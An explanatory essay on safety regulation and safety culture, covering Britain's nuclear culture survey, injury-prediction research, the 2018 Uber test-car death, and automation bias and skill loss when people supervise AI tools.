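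A captured regulator could still be worse than none if people trust its approval and stop checking for themselves. The MAX's certificate reassured airlines and passengers about an aircraft with a fatal flaw. An AI regulator should therefore state in its approvals what they do not cover, as with the reports of a central technical body. But official approval can be reliable, and America's aviation safety record before the MAX suggested that passengers were mostly right to trust it.

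The shortage of experts may be the hardest objection to answer. A regulator that cannot match the pay at AI companies will be tempted to delegate work to them, as the FAA did with Boeing. It can delegate fairly safely if it checks the new and dangerous parts itself and repeats a random sample of the other checks. The FAA's work on the MAX-7 and its arrangement to alternate weeks with Boeing suggest that this is feasible, though both used specialists in a mature field. If a government cannot hire enough people even for the most dangerous AI systems, it should approve fewer of them.

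### Secret uses

Publication and outside review are harder when the AI system is secret. A regulator of military AI may have to operate inside the defence ministry, where it can read secret files but few outsiders can judge how well it reviews them.

Governments can partly make up for this by having experts with security clearance, or a committee of legislators meeting in private, review the regulator's work. The regulator can also publish totals that reveal nothing about any particular system, such as how many safety cases it rejected and how many hazards remained open. Publishing the number of open hazards in the Nimrod's safety case, for example, would have helped Parliament a great deal without helping an enemy. Someone outside the project should decide what stays secret, because its managers have reason to hide embarrassing findings as well as sensitive ones.

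Secret systems can also move into civilian use. President Trump's 2025 orders envisioned the Energy and Defense Departments clearing commercial reactor designs first, so that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could review them less intensively. If governments did the same for AI, a hospital could end up using a model whose main safety tests the hospital's regulator had never seen. The civilian regulator should either get the full military evidence or repeat the tests, and in both cases it should test the model on the hospital's own work.

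## What is a safety culture, and can it be measured?

An organisation's safety culture is the shared values and habits that decide how it treats safety when safety conflicts with other aims. It affects whether an operator reports a small fault, for example, and whether a manager will stop production to investigate it. Even a well-funded regulator sees most sites for only a few days a year, so safety depends on how the people there behave the rest of the time. Regulators want to measure safety culture because a weak one might be visible before an accident happens.

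### From Chernobyl to other industries

The idea of a safety culture came out of the inquiries into the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers can learn from past disasters, describes how Soviet leaders pressed the nuclear industry to build reactors faster, and how the industry ignored design flaws in its hurry. On the night of the accident, the plant ran a safety test many hours late because nearby factories needed its electricity to meet their quarterly quotas. The late shift did not recognise how hazardous the reactor had become. Investigators could not attribute all this to one broken part. In 1991 an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published the first formal account of safety culture, which it said should make safety an "overriding priority".

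Other industries soon took up the idea. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, the Scottish judge Lord Cullen called for a culture that put safety first. He later examined the culture of Britain's railways, after 31 people died in the Ladbroke Grove crash of 1999. In aviation, the FAA draws on the work of the psychologist James Reason, according to the National Academies' *Safety Culture* (2024). Reason argued that staff will report their mistakes only if managers treat them fairly, and that the reports help only if the organisation learns from them and is flexible enough to change.

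In 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. A review panel found that BP had paid far more attention to personal safety, such as preventing falls, than to preventing fires and explosions. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, cites the panel in its guide for inspectors, *Safety culture assessment and improvement* (2025), and warns that an organisation can have a good culture for everyday safety and a poor one for major accidents.

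### Culture and climate

The psychologist Edgar Schein divided an organisation's culture into three levels. The most visible includes dress codes, office layouts and who gets promoted. The next level down consists of the values the organisation professes, for example in its mission statement. The deepest consists of shared assumptions, which people take so much for granted that they rarely put them into words. These assumptions are the hardest part of a culture to discover and to change.

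Safety climate is what staff say about safety at a given time. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire about the organisation's safety policies, procedures and practices. The National Academies warn that such surveys capture only the surface of a culture.

The Nimrod shows why the difference matters. If someone had surveyed the people responsible for its safety case in 2004, most would probably have said, sincerely, that they took safety seriously. Their climate score could have been high because they assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway", the same assumption that made them careless.

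For this reason, ONR wants nuclear operators to combine surveys with interviews, focus groups, document reviews and observation of people at work. It also expects an independent assessment at least every ten years by people from outside the organisation's culture, because insiders share its assumptions and find them hard to see.

### Can a good culture prevent every accident?

In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that did dangerous work with surprisingly few serious accidents, including air traffic control and US Navy aircraft carriers. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later described five traits of these "high-reliability organisations". The examples below apply these traits to the invented chemical plant whose AI system and automatic trip share a temperature sensor.

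1. Preoccupation with failure. Staff investigate a reading that stuck for a minute, even though nothing happened.
2. Reluctance to simplify. They don't settle for "sensor glitch" as the explanation, and ask what else uses that sensor.
3. Sensitivity to operations. Managers know what is happening on the plant today, not just what the procedures say.
4. Commitment to resilience. Staff practise recovering from failures that nobody predicted.
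5. Deference to expertise. In an emergency, the person who knows most about the problem makes the decision, whatever their rank.

The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic, arguing in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. In a tightly coupled system, each event quickly causes the next, so people have little time to step in. A nuclear reactor has both properties. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because staff have weeks to fix a timetabling mistake. Perrow added that extra safety devices can make matters worse by creating new interactions.

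Both theories are hard to test. The Berkeley researchers chose organisations with good records, so they could not show how many others had the same habits and still suffered a disaster. Perrow's theory gives no expected rate of accidents, so decades without one do not refute it.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Perrow can be right that no organisation will prevent every accident while the Berkeley researchers are right that good habits prevent many. They still disagree about whether the accidents nobody can prevent are rare enough to accept. Perrow thought that in nuclear power they were not, and wanted to abandon it. His argument gives regulators a good reason not to accept a strong culture as a substitute for physical safeguards. Alert staff at the chemical plant might well discover the shared sensor, but the plant should still have a second one.

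### The British nuclear inventory

In 2022 ONR commissioned researchers at the University of Manchester to develop a questionnaire, the Nuclear Industry Safety Culture Inventory (NISCI). *Development of a safety culture model and measure* (Shaw, 2023) reports that all 17 organisations that run Britain's 35 licensed nuclear sites took part in the research.

The full questionnaire has 60 statements, which yield scores from 1 to 5 on six "dimensions" of culture. Each dimension has two or three parts, 15 in all. The table shows one part of each dimension, with scores from *A Practical Guide for Enhancing Safety Culture*, which ONR issued to managers in July 2026. Higher scores are always better, because the scoring reverses the answers to negative statements.

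| Dimension | Part shown | Sample statement | Industry average | "Score to investigate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior leadership | Consistency | "Senior leaders practice what they preach when it comes to safety." | 3.79 | 3.50 |
| Line management | Consistency | "My line manager says one thing about safety but does another." | 4.42 | 4.26 |
| Immersion | Disengagement | "I tend to switch off when safety is talked about." | 4.14 | 3.94 |
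| Accountability | Presence of accountability | "People at this organisation get away with poor safety behaviour." | 3.65 | 3.32 |
| Challenge | Questioning attitude | "If something seems unsafe, I stop and question why." | 4.41 | 4.27 |
| Reporting | Confidence | "Safety concerns are acted on as soon as they are raised." | 3.64 | 3.32 |

Siegl, Clarke and colleagues describe in *Development of a Nuclear Industry Safety Culture Inventory (NISCI)* how the Manchester team built and tested the inventory. The team drafted statements from interviews and earlier surveys, then asked 14 workers to think aloud while answering. The workers repeatedly said their answers depended on which managers a question meant, so the team split leadership into senior leaders and line managers. It then surveyed 952 people at eight organisations and 3,480 people at 15, and cut the list from 90 statements to 60 by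 merging and removing those that did not fit the model.

The team also tested whether the scores matched safety performance. Together, the six dimensions explained 48% of the variation in how staff rated their organisation's safety performance, and 17% of the variation in how they rated their own. This is weak evidence because the same people gave both sets of answers in the same survey, and someone who is unhappy with their employer will probably rate it low on everything.

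In a better test, 67 ONR inspectors rated the organisations they knew on 11 statements about safety performance. The organisations they rated above average scored higher on all six dimensions. But the comparison covered only 15 organisations, and two of the 11 statements were about how open an organisation was with ONR and how promptly it responded to ONR's feedback. An organisation that got on well with its inspectors would therefore be rated higher, whether or not it was safer.

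The team did not compare the scores with accidents because nuclear accidents are too rare and the organisations had no common set of safety records for a fair comparison. Siegl and colleagues also note that other industries would have to test the questionnaire again before relying on it, so an AI developer or a hospital could not simply copy it.

### How managers should use the scores

ONR tells managers to begin with the full survey, which takes about 20 minutes, and compare the results with the industry's. The "score to investigate" is one standard deviation below the average, roughly the bottom 15% of organisations. When a score is that low, managers should use interviews and focus groups to find out why, agree changes with the workforce, and later repeat the survey or the relevant part of it.

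Suppose a site scores 3.2 for confidence in reporting on a survey. Managers might be ignoring reports, or they might be fixing the problems but never telling the people who raised them. These faults need different remedies, and the score doesn't show which one is present, though a focus group might.

The first results suggest that staff commonly doubt anyone will act on their concerns. They gave an average score of 3.81 for feeling safe to raise concerns, but only 3.44 for confidence that anyone would act on them. ONR thinks a sense of futility may discourage reporting more than fear does.

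The benchmark could mislead a large operator. ONR's industry averages give each of the 15 organisations equal weight, so that the biggest do not dominate. For all 15 parts of the questionnaire, these averages are higher than the averages over individual respondents, so organisations with more respondents must have tended to score lower. If these were also the larger employers, a big organisation could score below the benchmark and still be typical for its size.

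### Do the scores predict accidents?

The best evidence comes from meta-analyses, which pool many studies. Most of these studies used other questionnaires and counted ordinary workplace injuries. The meta-analyses give their results as correlations, where −1 would mean that a better safety climate always went with fewer injuries and 0 would mean that the two were unrelated.

If researchers measure safety climate before they count injuries, a correlation at least shows that the climate score predicted injuries. If they ask about climate after the injuries, the injuries may have shaped the answers, because someone who has just seen a colleague break an arm is likely to think less of the company's safety policies. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) therefore separated the two kinds of study. The table compares its results with those of a 2006 meta-analysis by Sharon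 Clarke, who later led the Manchester team.

| Meta-analysis | Climate measured before the injuries | Climate measured after the injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Beus and colleagues, averages for groups of workers | −0.24 | −0.29 |
| Beus and colleagues, individual workers | Only one study | −0.16 |
| Clarke, groups and individuals combined | −0.33 | −0.22 |

The two analyses disagree about whether the link is stronger when climate is measured before injuries or after them. In the analysis by Beus and colleagues, the margins of error for the two results overlap heavily, so the difference may be due to chance. Both found that climate measured beforehand predicts injuries on average.

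The prediction is weak, though. A correlation of −0.24 means climate accounts for about 6% of the variation in injuries. Assuming bell-shaped distributions, about 58 of every 100 workplaces in the worse half for climate would also be in the worse half for injuries, compared with 42 of every 100 in the better half for climate. Results also varied a lot between settings. Beus and colleagues estimated that the true correlation could be anywhere from −0.65 to 0.18, so in some workplaces a good climate score may not predict fewer injuries.

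The real link could be stronger than these figures suggest. An American government audit found that up to two-thirds of workplace injuries may go unreported, partly because workers fear discipline or losing a bonus. A workplace with a good culture may record more of its injuries, which would make the benefit look smaller. However, the fact that climate scores predict injuries does not prove that a better climate prevents them. Dangerous work may lead staff to give low scores and also injure more of them the following year.

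The part of safety climate that predicted injuries most reliably was how committed staff thought their managers were to safety. Scores also predicted less well when researchers counted injuries over a longer period, so an old survey is probably a poor guide for a regulator.

None of this shows that a survey can predict a disaster. Texas City is a reason to doubt that it can, because a company that prevents falls can still overlook the risk of an explosion.

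### Can people game a survey?

Staff can easily see which answers make an organisation look good. The Manchester surveys were research, so they do not show how staff would answer if a licence or their manager's bonus depended on the result. Fines changed how many injuries American employers reported, and survey answers could change in the same way. A regulator that punished low scores would probably raise the scores without making sites safer.

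A survey can mislead even when nobody cheats, because the people who answer may differ from those who don't. ONR considers a response rate above 30% adequate. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of a site's staff respond and rate their confidence in reporting at 4.0 on average, while the other 70% are too cynical to take part and would have averaged 3.0. The site would report 4.0, well above the industry average, but the true figure would be 3.3, just low enough for ONR to recommend investigating. The FAA's surveys of its own safety staff had response rates of 30% in 2022 and 37% in 2023, compared with 70% or more at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

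### Is "poor culture" just a label for organisations that had an accident?

ONR's guide for inspectors describes the investigations of Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima and other events as "compelling evidence" that safety culture matters. But these investigations, like the one into Buncefield, started from a failure, so they could not show how many plants with equally poor cultures had no accident. After a disaster, an ignored warning looks like a sign of bad culture, though at the time it may have been one of hundreds, most of them harmless.

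The injury studies partly answer this objection, because some researchers measured climate before anyone was hurt. For disasters, no comparable evidence exists.

Blaming a poor safety culture can also be too convenient, because it spreads responsibility across everyone, including people who had no say in the decisions that mattered. The useful findings about Buncefield were specific, such as the missing padlock and the lack of engineering support, which an inspector could have discovered before the explosion. A finding of poor culture is much more useful when it rests on facts like these.

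### Culture is not a component

Kroll and colleagues object to treating culture as something an organisation can install, following the sociologist Susan Silbey, who criticised engineers for thinking of culture as a kind of operating system. In their view, a culture grows out of an organisation's history, incentives and distribution of power. A culture can make it acceptable for a junior pilot to overrule a captain, but the airline will back the junior pilot afterwards only if it has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe.

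The clearest example Kroll and colleagues give is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Several engineers had warned repeatedly against launching in the cold, but managers under pressure at NASA and its contractor went ahead. Kroll and colleagues also cite experiments in which researchers appointed one team member to argue against the majority. This had little effect when the others regarded the dissent as a formality.

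They think AI companies are making the same mistake by adding a review step, a set of documents or an official critic and then treating the safety problem as solved. A critic without independence, information or influence may only create the appearance of scrutiny.

The argument is persuasive, but much of it rests on famous failures, so it has the same hindsight problem as the inquiries. It also doesn't show that measuring culture is useless. The British nuclear results illustrate the gap that Kroll and colleagues describe. Staff gave their highest scores, 4.40 on average, to their readiness to challenge unsafe practices and notice warning signs, and some of their lowest to whether anyone would act on what they reported. But the argument gives reason to doubt that a training course will fix the problems behind a low score. The score may rise because staff have learned the right answers, while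 managers continue to ignore what they report.

### What a regulator can conclude from a low score

British law does not prescribe a safety culture, so a low survey score is not evidence of a breach there. ONR's inspectors judge whether the operator has assessed its culture competently and acted on the results. They do not grade the culture from the survey, and ONR says a survey without interviews or other qualitative work will usually not be enough.

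A low score does not show that a site is dangerous. The "score to investigate" compares each organisation with the others, so some will be near or below it even if the whole industry is very safe. If scores on the questionnaire's 15 parts were unrelated, about nine in ten organisations would fall below the score to investigate on at least one part. The real share is smaller because the scores tend to rise and fall together, but a single low score is still not unusual.

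Scores from small groups need even more caution. In a team of ten with an average confidence score of 3.64, one person changing their score from 4 to 1 would lower the average to 3.34, almost low enough to investigate. For this reason, ONR tells managers not to use the benchmarks for individual teams.

A regulator can reasonably use a low score as a reason to inspect and a guide to what to inspect. If confidence in reporting is low, an inspector could choose 20 recent safety reports at random and find out what managers did about each one. If they dealt with 18 promptly, the main problem is probably communication. If 12 are still open after a year, the inspector has evidence of a much more serious problem than a low score, and that evidence does not depend on anyone's opinion.

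A high safety culture score should carry less weight. Scores are too weakly linked to injuries to justify fewer inspections, and the Nimrod team might have scored well. The most worrying result may be a low score that managers have known about for years without trying to explain it.

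## How is a safety culture built and kept when AI does part of the work?

Managers who learn from a survey that their safety culture is weak still have to work out what to change. AI makes this harder because it can leave people with little to do except watch a machine that is nearly always right. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and the investigation shows in detail how the company let this kind of monitoring fail.

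### Uber's test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk, when a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed her. An Uber employee, the vehicle operator, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The table shows the last few seconds, which the NTSB reconstructed from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

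| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classified her as a bicycle outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | It classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle in the car's path and withheld braking for one second |
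| 0.2 | It sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently |
| 0.02 | The operator turned the steering wheel |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where Herzberg had been, so it could not determine that she was crossing. It could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only after consistently tracking them as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

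Uber's engineers had added the one-second pause because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. The system did not alert the operator during the pause. When the pause ended, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether, and by then it was too late to prevent it. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. Volvo's simulations suggested that its standard car might have avoided Herzberg or hit her more slowly.

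That left the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. Earlier that evening, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting.

### The second operator and the missing safety manager

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car. The second sat in the passenger seat and labelled unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave the driver a tablet that made labelling easier, combined the two jobs and used the spare staff to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people. The second operator's main job had not been to watch the road, but they would probably have noticed a driver watching a television show.

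Uber had cameras on its operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Half lost their jobs and half got more training. Finding that many violations with so little checking should have led Uber to review recordings routinely. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed recordings of the operator in the crash, who had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

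The Uber division's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, but the division had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also had the safety manager's duties, but no experience in safety. As a result, nobody had the job of comparing what different teams knew. Uber's trainers used motorised dummies to teach operators to expect jaywalkers, while its engineers had built software that did not account for them.

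The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and failure to guard against operators losing concentration, "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". It also cited Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight. An inspector could have established the facts behind the finding about culture in an afternoon, a month before the crash.

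### What Uber changed, and what the authorities required

Uber stopped its road tests the next day and resumed them nine months later, with two people in each car, at speeds below 25 mph, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. It left Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second pause. A new camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also hired experienced safety managers and moved training and operational safety into a separate department. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the point of impact and stopped in time.

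Arizona had required almost nothing of Uber. A company that kept a person in the car did not have to apply for permission or describe how it would manage the risk. The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, invited developers to send in assessments of their own safety but neither required nor evaluated them. When the NTSB reported in November 2019, only 16 developers had sent one, while 62 held permits to test in California alone.

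The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require these assessments and evaluate them, and that Arizona have experts review each developer's risk plan before allowing tests. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, which records changes up to September 2024, does not mark any of these recommendations as closed. It says there are no federal risk management requirements for testing automated vehicles on public roads.

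### Leaders who accept delay, and workers who can stop

Staff learn how much safety matters from what their leaders do when safety costs money. Uber's staff saw the company remove a safeguard so that it could run more cars. The nine-month halt was a better sign, but it came only after a death. It is more useful for staff to see leaders accept a delay before anyone gets hurt. The injury research supports this view, because staff's opinion of their managers' commitment predicted injuries better than any other part of safety climate. However, this finding doesn't prove that a manager who starts accepting delays will prevent accidents.

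Leaders also need to understand the danger well enough to know when a delay is worth it. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* (2024), a paper from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, notes that Boeing added a board member with experience of aviation operations after the 737 MAX crashes. It advises companies that adopt AI not to place their AI experts too far down the organisation.

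Workers need authority to stop work too, because they often see a danger first. While the Piper Alpha oil platform burned in 1988, neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil into the pipelines they shared with it, partly because their managers were reluctant to halt production on their own judgement. Since its crash, Uber has let any employee report a concern and ask for testing to stop. A stronger policy lets workers stop the work themselves and explain afterwards.

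Most justified stops will look like mistakes. Suppose that a needless stop costs a plant £20,000 and an accident would cost £50 million. Stopping is then worthwhile whenever the chance of an accident is above 1 in 2,500, so a worker who stops at that threshold will have stopped needlessly 2,499 times out of 2,500. If a manager complains about each false alarm, workers will soon raise no alarms at all, even when the danger is real.

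AI can weaken this authority without anyone changing the rules. If a plant can no longer run without its AI system, switching the system off means losing production, and an operator who mildly doubts its advice will probably leave it on. The plant therefore needs a safe way to run without AI, and staff who have practised it.

### Reporting near misses without blame

In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way into Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly survived. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

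The FAA responded by setting up a national reporting programme in 1975. Few pilots wanted to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over them, took over collecting the reports. Its staff remove the names, look for patterns and send out warnings. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA generally waives the penalty, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident.

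The programme's history is good evidence about what makes people report, but much weaker evidence about how many crashes the reports prevent, because nobody can count crashes that didn't happen.

In what aviation calls a "just culture", organizations do not punish staff for honest mistakes that fit their training and experience, but they do punish gross negligence and deliberate violations. Uber asked operators to report their own and their colleagues' violations, but it could fire them for using a phone at the wheel. Punishing this was reasonable, because watching television while supervising a test car is not an honest mistake. But Uber could not then expect operators to confess, and once it had removed the second operator, nobody else in the car could report violations, so it needed to check the recordings.

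### Separate safety staff and practice at failure

A separate safety team can object to a plan without missing its own production target. Uber reorganised for this reason, making its safety and training teams independent of those developing and testing the software. Kroll and colleagues also want senior safety roles, and rewards for "curmudgeons" who habitually look for what could go wrong. The evidence comes from accidents in which nobody filled this role, so it can't show how much a safety department helps on average. A safety department at Uber would have needed the power to keep the second operator in the car. A department that can only give advice may even do harm if everyone else concludes that safety is no longer their job.

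Rehearsing failures is the practice with the most direct experimental support where AI is concerned. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Adam Stein, 2026) draws on research in aviation, medicine and the armed forces to consider how AI may affect nuclear safety reviews. It reports that people rely less blindly on automation after training that includes deliberate failures. Telling them that automation can fail works less well, and neither method eliminates blind reliance.

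Real failures may be too rare to keep staff alert. Suppose an AI system at a chemical plant gives bad advice once in 1,000 recommendations, and an operator handles 50 a week. The operator would see bad advice about once every five months. If trainers planted one harmless false recommendation a week in a simulator or a protected part of the system, the operator would get regular practice and the plant would learn how often staff catch false recommendations. If staff caught 40 of 50 over a year, the plant could estimate that the true catch rate was between about 67% and 89%.

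### When people stop checking the machine

Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's output without checking it properly. It causes errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the machine gave no warning, as the Uber operator did, and errors of commission, when they follow bad advice despite evidence against it.

Most of the quantitative evidence comes from medicine. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), which Stein summarises, clinicians in 13 American states diagnosed written cases. An accurate AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased model's output came with explanations, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the 2.2-point difference could be due to chance.

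If sound AI help adds roughly four points and flawed help takes away eleven, AI help would improve diagnosis on average as long as fewer than about a quarter of cases got flawed help. That is a good argument for using AI in ordinary diagnosis, but it is less reassuring for a reactor, where one bad decision can outweigh years of slightly better ones.

Other studies also show people following wrong automated advice. When Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003) gave junior doctors deliberately wrong computer readings of heart traces, the doctors' accuracy fell from 57% to 48%. Across several experiments, clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases after receiving automated advice. In a simulator study by Mosier and colleagues (1998), pilots shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, although they had said they would not.

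Today's AI models are far more accurate than the tools in the older studies, but that may not help with this particular problem. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. Suppose an AI tool produces 1,000 findings, gets 5% of them wrong, and its users catch 80% of the errors. Ten get through. If a better version gets only 2% wrong but its users relax and catch only 40%, twelve get through. (These figures are invented.)

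Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems the automation had not flagged, which is a reason for Uber not to rely on the second operator alone. The same researchers found that people made fewer errors of both kinds when they felt personally accountable, but complying with a procedure did not protect them in the same way.

An organisation can act on this finding and still have blame-free reporting, although the two seem to conflict. It can hold people accountable for whether they checked, which they control, without punishing them for an honest misjudgement. A reviewer who writes "I compared this with the drawing and it matched" has accepted responsibility for checking, even if the drawing later turns out to be wrong.

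### Losing the skill to check

Someone who rarely does a task by hand may become unable to tell when the machine has done it badly. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for a loss of skill at four Polish hospitals and clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one growth of the type that can become cancer in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain part of the fall, but the doctors were experienced and the fall took only months.

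In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France flight over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The crew did not carry out the necessary manual recovery, and all 228 people on board died. Stein warns against blaming automation bias alone, but sees the accident as an example of how skills shaped by automation can fail when the automation fails.

HSE plans to study how "cognitive offloading" (leaving mental work to a machine) affects people's performance in major-hazard and critical infrastructure industries. The project, ThinkSHARP, is planned for the same year as HSE's new guidance on AI, so employers may get the guidance before the findings.

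In the meantime, the obvious remedy is to do some of the work without AI on a regular schedule. Stein recommends this for nuclear reviewers, and points out that the organisation also has to keep the older tools, data and procedures the reviewers would need. Managers looking for savings may be tempted to cut these, because nobody uses them in a normal month.

### Who is responsible when the AI was wrong?

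A pilot who crashes will look reckless for having ignored an AI system's advice or careless for having followed bad advice. The EUROCONTROL paper calls this a double bind and predicts that after an accident, developers will argue that the human was in charge, even if their system heavily influenced the human's decision. Pilots who foresee this may follow the AI in every doubtful case, or leave their real reasoning out of their reports.

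Dobbe describes a wider tendency to blame front-line operators for failures they had little control over. The Uber operator is a difficult case, because she broke a clear rule but her employer had given her a job that people do badly. Prosecutors charged her but decided they had no basis for charging Uber. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Organisations can write down beforehand who may overrule the AI and what training they need first. They can also promise that nobody will be penalised for overruling it in good faith. A court may not uphold that promise, so the EUROCONTROL paper recommends that lawyers test such rules in simulated cases.

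Its wider conclusions are speculative. Three experts went through EUROCONTROL's 48-question culture survey and judged how an AI assistant that acts on its own initiative might change the answers. Aviation did not yet have such assistants. The experts expected the largest effects on colleagues' commitment to safety, the handling of risk, and just culture and reporting, and little effect on managers' commitment. The possible effects were split about evenly between good and bad. For example, an assistant might provide a second check on people's work, or staff might come to see safety as the AI's job.

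The paper describes a small project that supports the hopeful view. Analysts first tried to find patterns in an airport's incident data with machine learning, but failed because there were too few incidents. When they showed the data to the people who ran the airport, a pattern soon emerged.

### Near misses that nobody sees

An operator who corrects a dangerous temperature by hand knows that something went wrong and can report it. If an AI system makes the correction, staff may never notice the problem. Reports of near misses will then fall, and managers could easily conclude that the plant has become safer when its staff are only seeing fewer of the problems.

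Uber's one-second pause could have hidden near misses, because if a hazard disappeared during the pause, the car drove on and the operator got no alert. The software recorded its own data, so engineers could have counted these events and examined a sample. AI systems may therefore leave better evidence of near misses than people do, but the evidence is useful only if somebody has the job of reviewing it. The EUROCONTROL paper suggests using an assistant's records to reconstruct incidents and to find procedures that don't work in practice. It also warns managers not to let the assistant become a "snitch", since staff who expect it to report them will find ways around it.

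Updates can also leave staff checking the wrong things. Staff gradually learn where a model tends to fail, and they check those cases more carefully. An update can fix those weaknesses and introduce new ones, which also puts the written risk assessment out of date. Before an update goes live, the plant should review the assessment, tell operators what has changed and train them on the new version's known failures. Staff need retesting too, because how carefully they check in the first month is a poor guide to how carefully they will check two years later.

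### When the reviewers use AI too

Regulators and safety analysts have begun to consider using AI to read long safety documents, and these reviewers are open to the same bias. Stein thinks slow reviews are safer than split-second decisions in some ways, because reviewers have time to think, several people see the document, and they have to give written reasons. But over months or years they may get used to an AI tool that is nearly always right, and each may assume that a colleague has checked its output, as people did with the Nimrod safety case.

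For the findings that matter most to safety, Stein wants a qualified reviewer to reach an initial view before seeing the AI's. He also wants regulators to plant errors to see whether reviewers catch them, and to track how often reviewers disagree with the tool. A falling rate of disagreement could mean that the tool has improved or that reviewers have stopped reading, and the planted errors would help regulators tell which.

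Stein extrapolates from aviation and medicine because nuclear regulators have used AI too little to provide direct evidence of skill loss among their reviewers. His proposals require few enough resources that this indirect evidence justifies them. If a regulator waits for proof that its reviewers have lost their skills, it may no longer have anyone who can train their replacements.

### How a culture decays

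In her study of the space shuttle Challenger, the sociologist Diane Vaughan called one way that a safety culture decays the "normalization of deviance". People break a rule for a good reason and nothing bad happens, so they break it again until it no longer seems like a rule. Their experience misleads them because accidents are rare. If skipping a check adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident each time, a crew can skip it 100 times and still have about a 90% chance of seeing no harm. Uber had rules on drug tests and phones, but it applied the drug-test rule sporadically and seldom checked whether people followed the phone rule.

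Cost pressure encourages this because the saving is visible before the added risk is. For example, combining two operators' jobs immediately produced more test miles. Kroll and colleagues add that organisations undervalue maintenance and often leave it out of their risk models, so a safeguard can decay without changing the calculated risk.

Staff turnover removes the people who remember why a rule exists. If 15% of a plant's staff leave each year, whatever their length of service, about 20% of those who worked there during an accident will remain ten years later. An AI system can make this worse if new staff ask it what to do and never learn the reasons from a longer-serving colleague.

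An organisation can slow the decay of its safety culture by recording the reason for each rule next to the rule, giving every exception an expiry date so that someone has to argue for renewing it, and telling new staff about past accidents in detail. These measures are sensible, but nobody has good figures on how well they work.

Some reforms add paperwork but do little to change behaviour. The NTSB criticised Uber for putting its phone policy in a general booklet instead of having operators sign it separately, and Uber now has them sign. But the operator in the 2018 Tempe crash had already been trained on the policy. Regular checks of the camera recordings would have been much more likely than a signature to stop her using her phone.

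### Does regulation help?

An outside inspector can strengthen the position of a company's own safety staff, who can tell their managers that a regulator will ask about a decision. Pennsylvania's rules for test cars, which the Uber crash strongly influenced, show how this might work. A developer that wants to test above 25 mph with only one operator has to show the state that the operator has had enhanced training. A safety employee who wanted to keep the second operator could point to that condition. The NTSB found that all six developers testing in the state used two operators. All six also had to supply more information before they got a permit, although applying was voluntary.

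This is encouraging, but the developers may have kept two operators because of the crash rather than the rules. The American inspection studies do not settle the matter either, because they measured injuries, not culture.

Regulation can also reward paperwork. The NTSB found that the voluntary assessments developers sent to NHTSA varied widely in detail, and later concluded that many lacked meaningful safety information. NHTSA did not evaluate the assessments, so a developer gained nothing by being frank.

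A badly chosen measure can make a system more dangerous. California requires developers of self-driving cars to report each year how often the software hands control back to the driver or the driver takes over. Critics point out that a developer could improve its figures by letting the software keep driving longer in doubtful situations, while a cautious developer whose software hands back control early would look worse.

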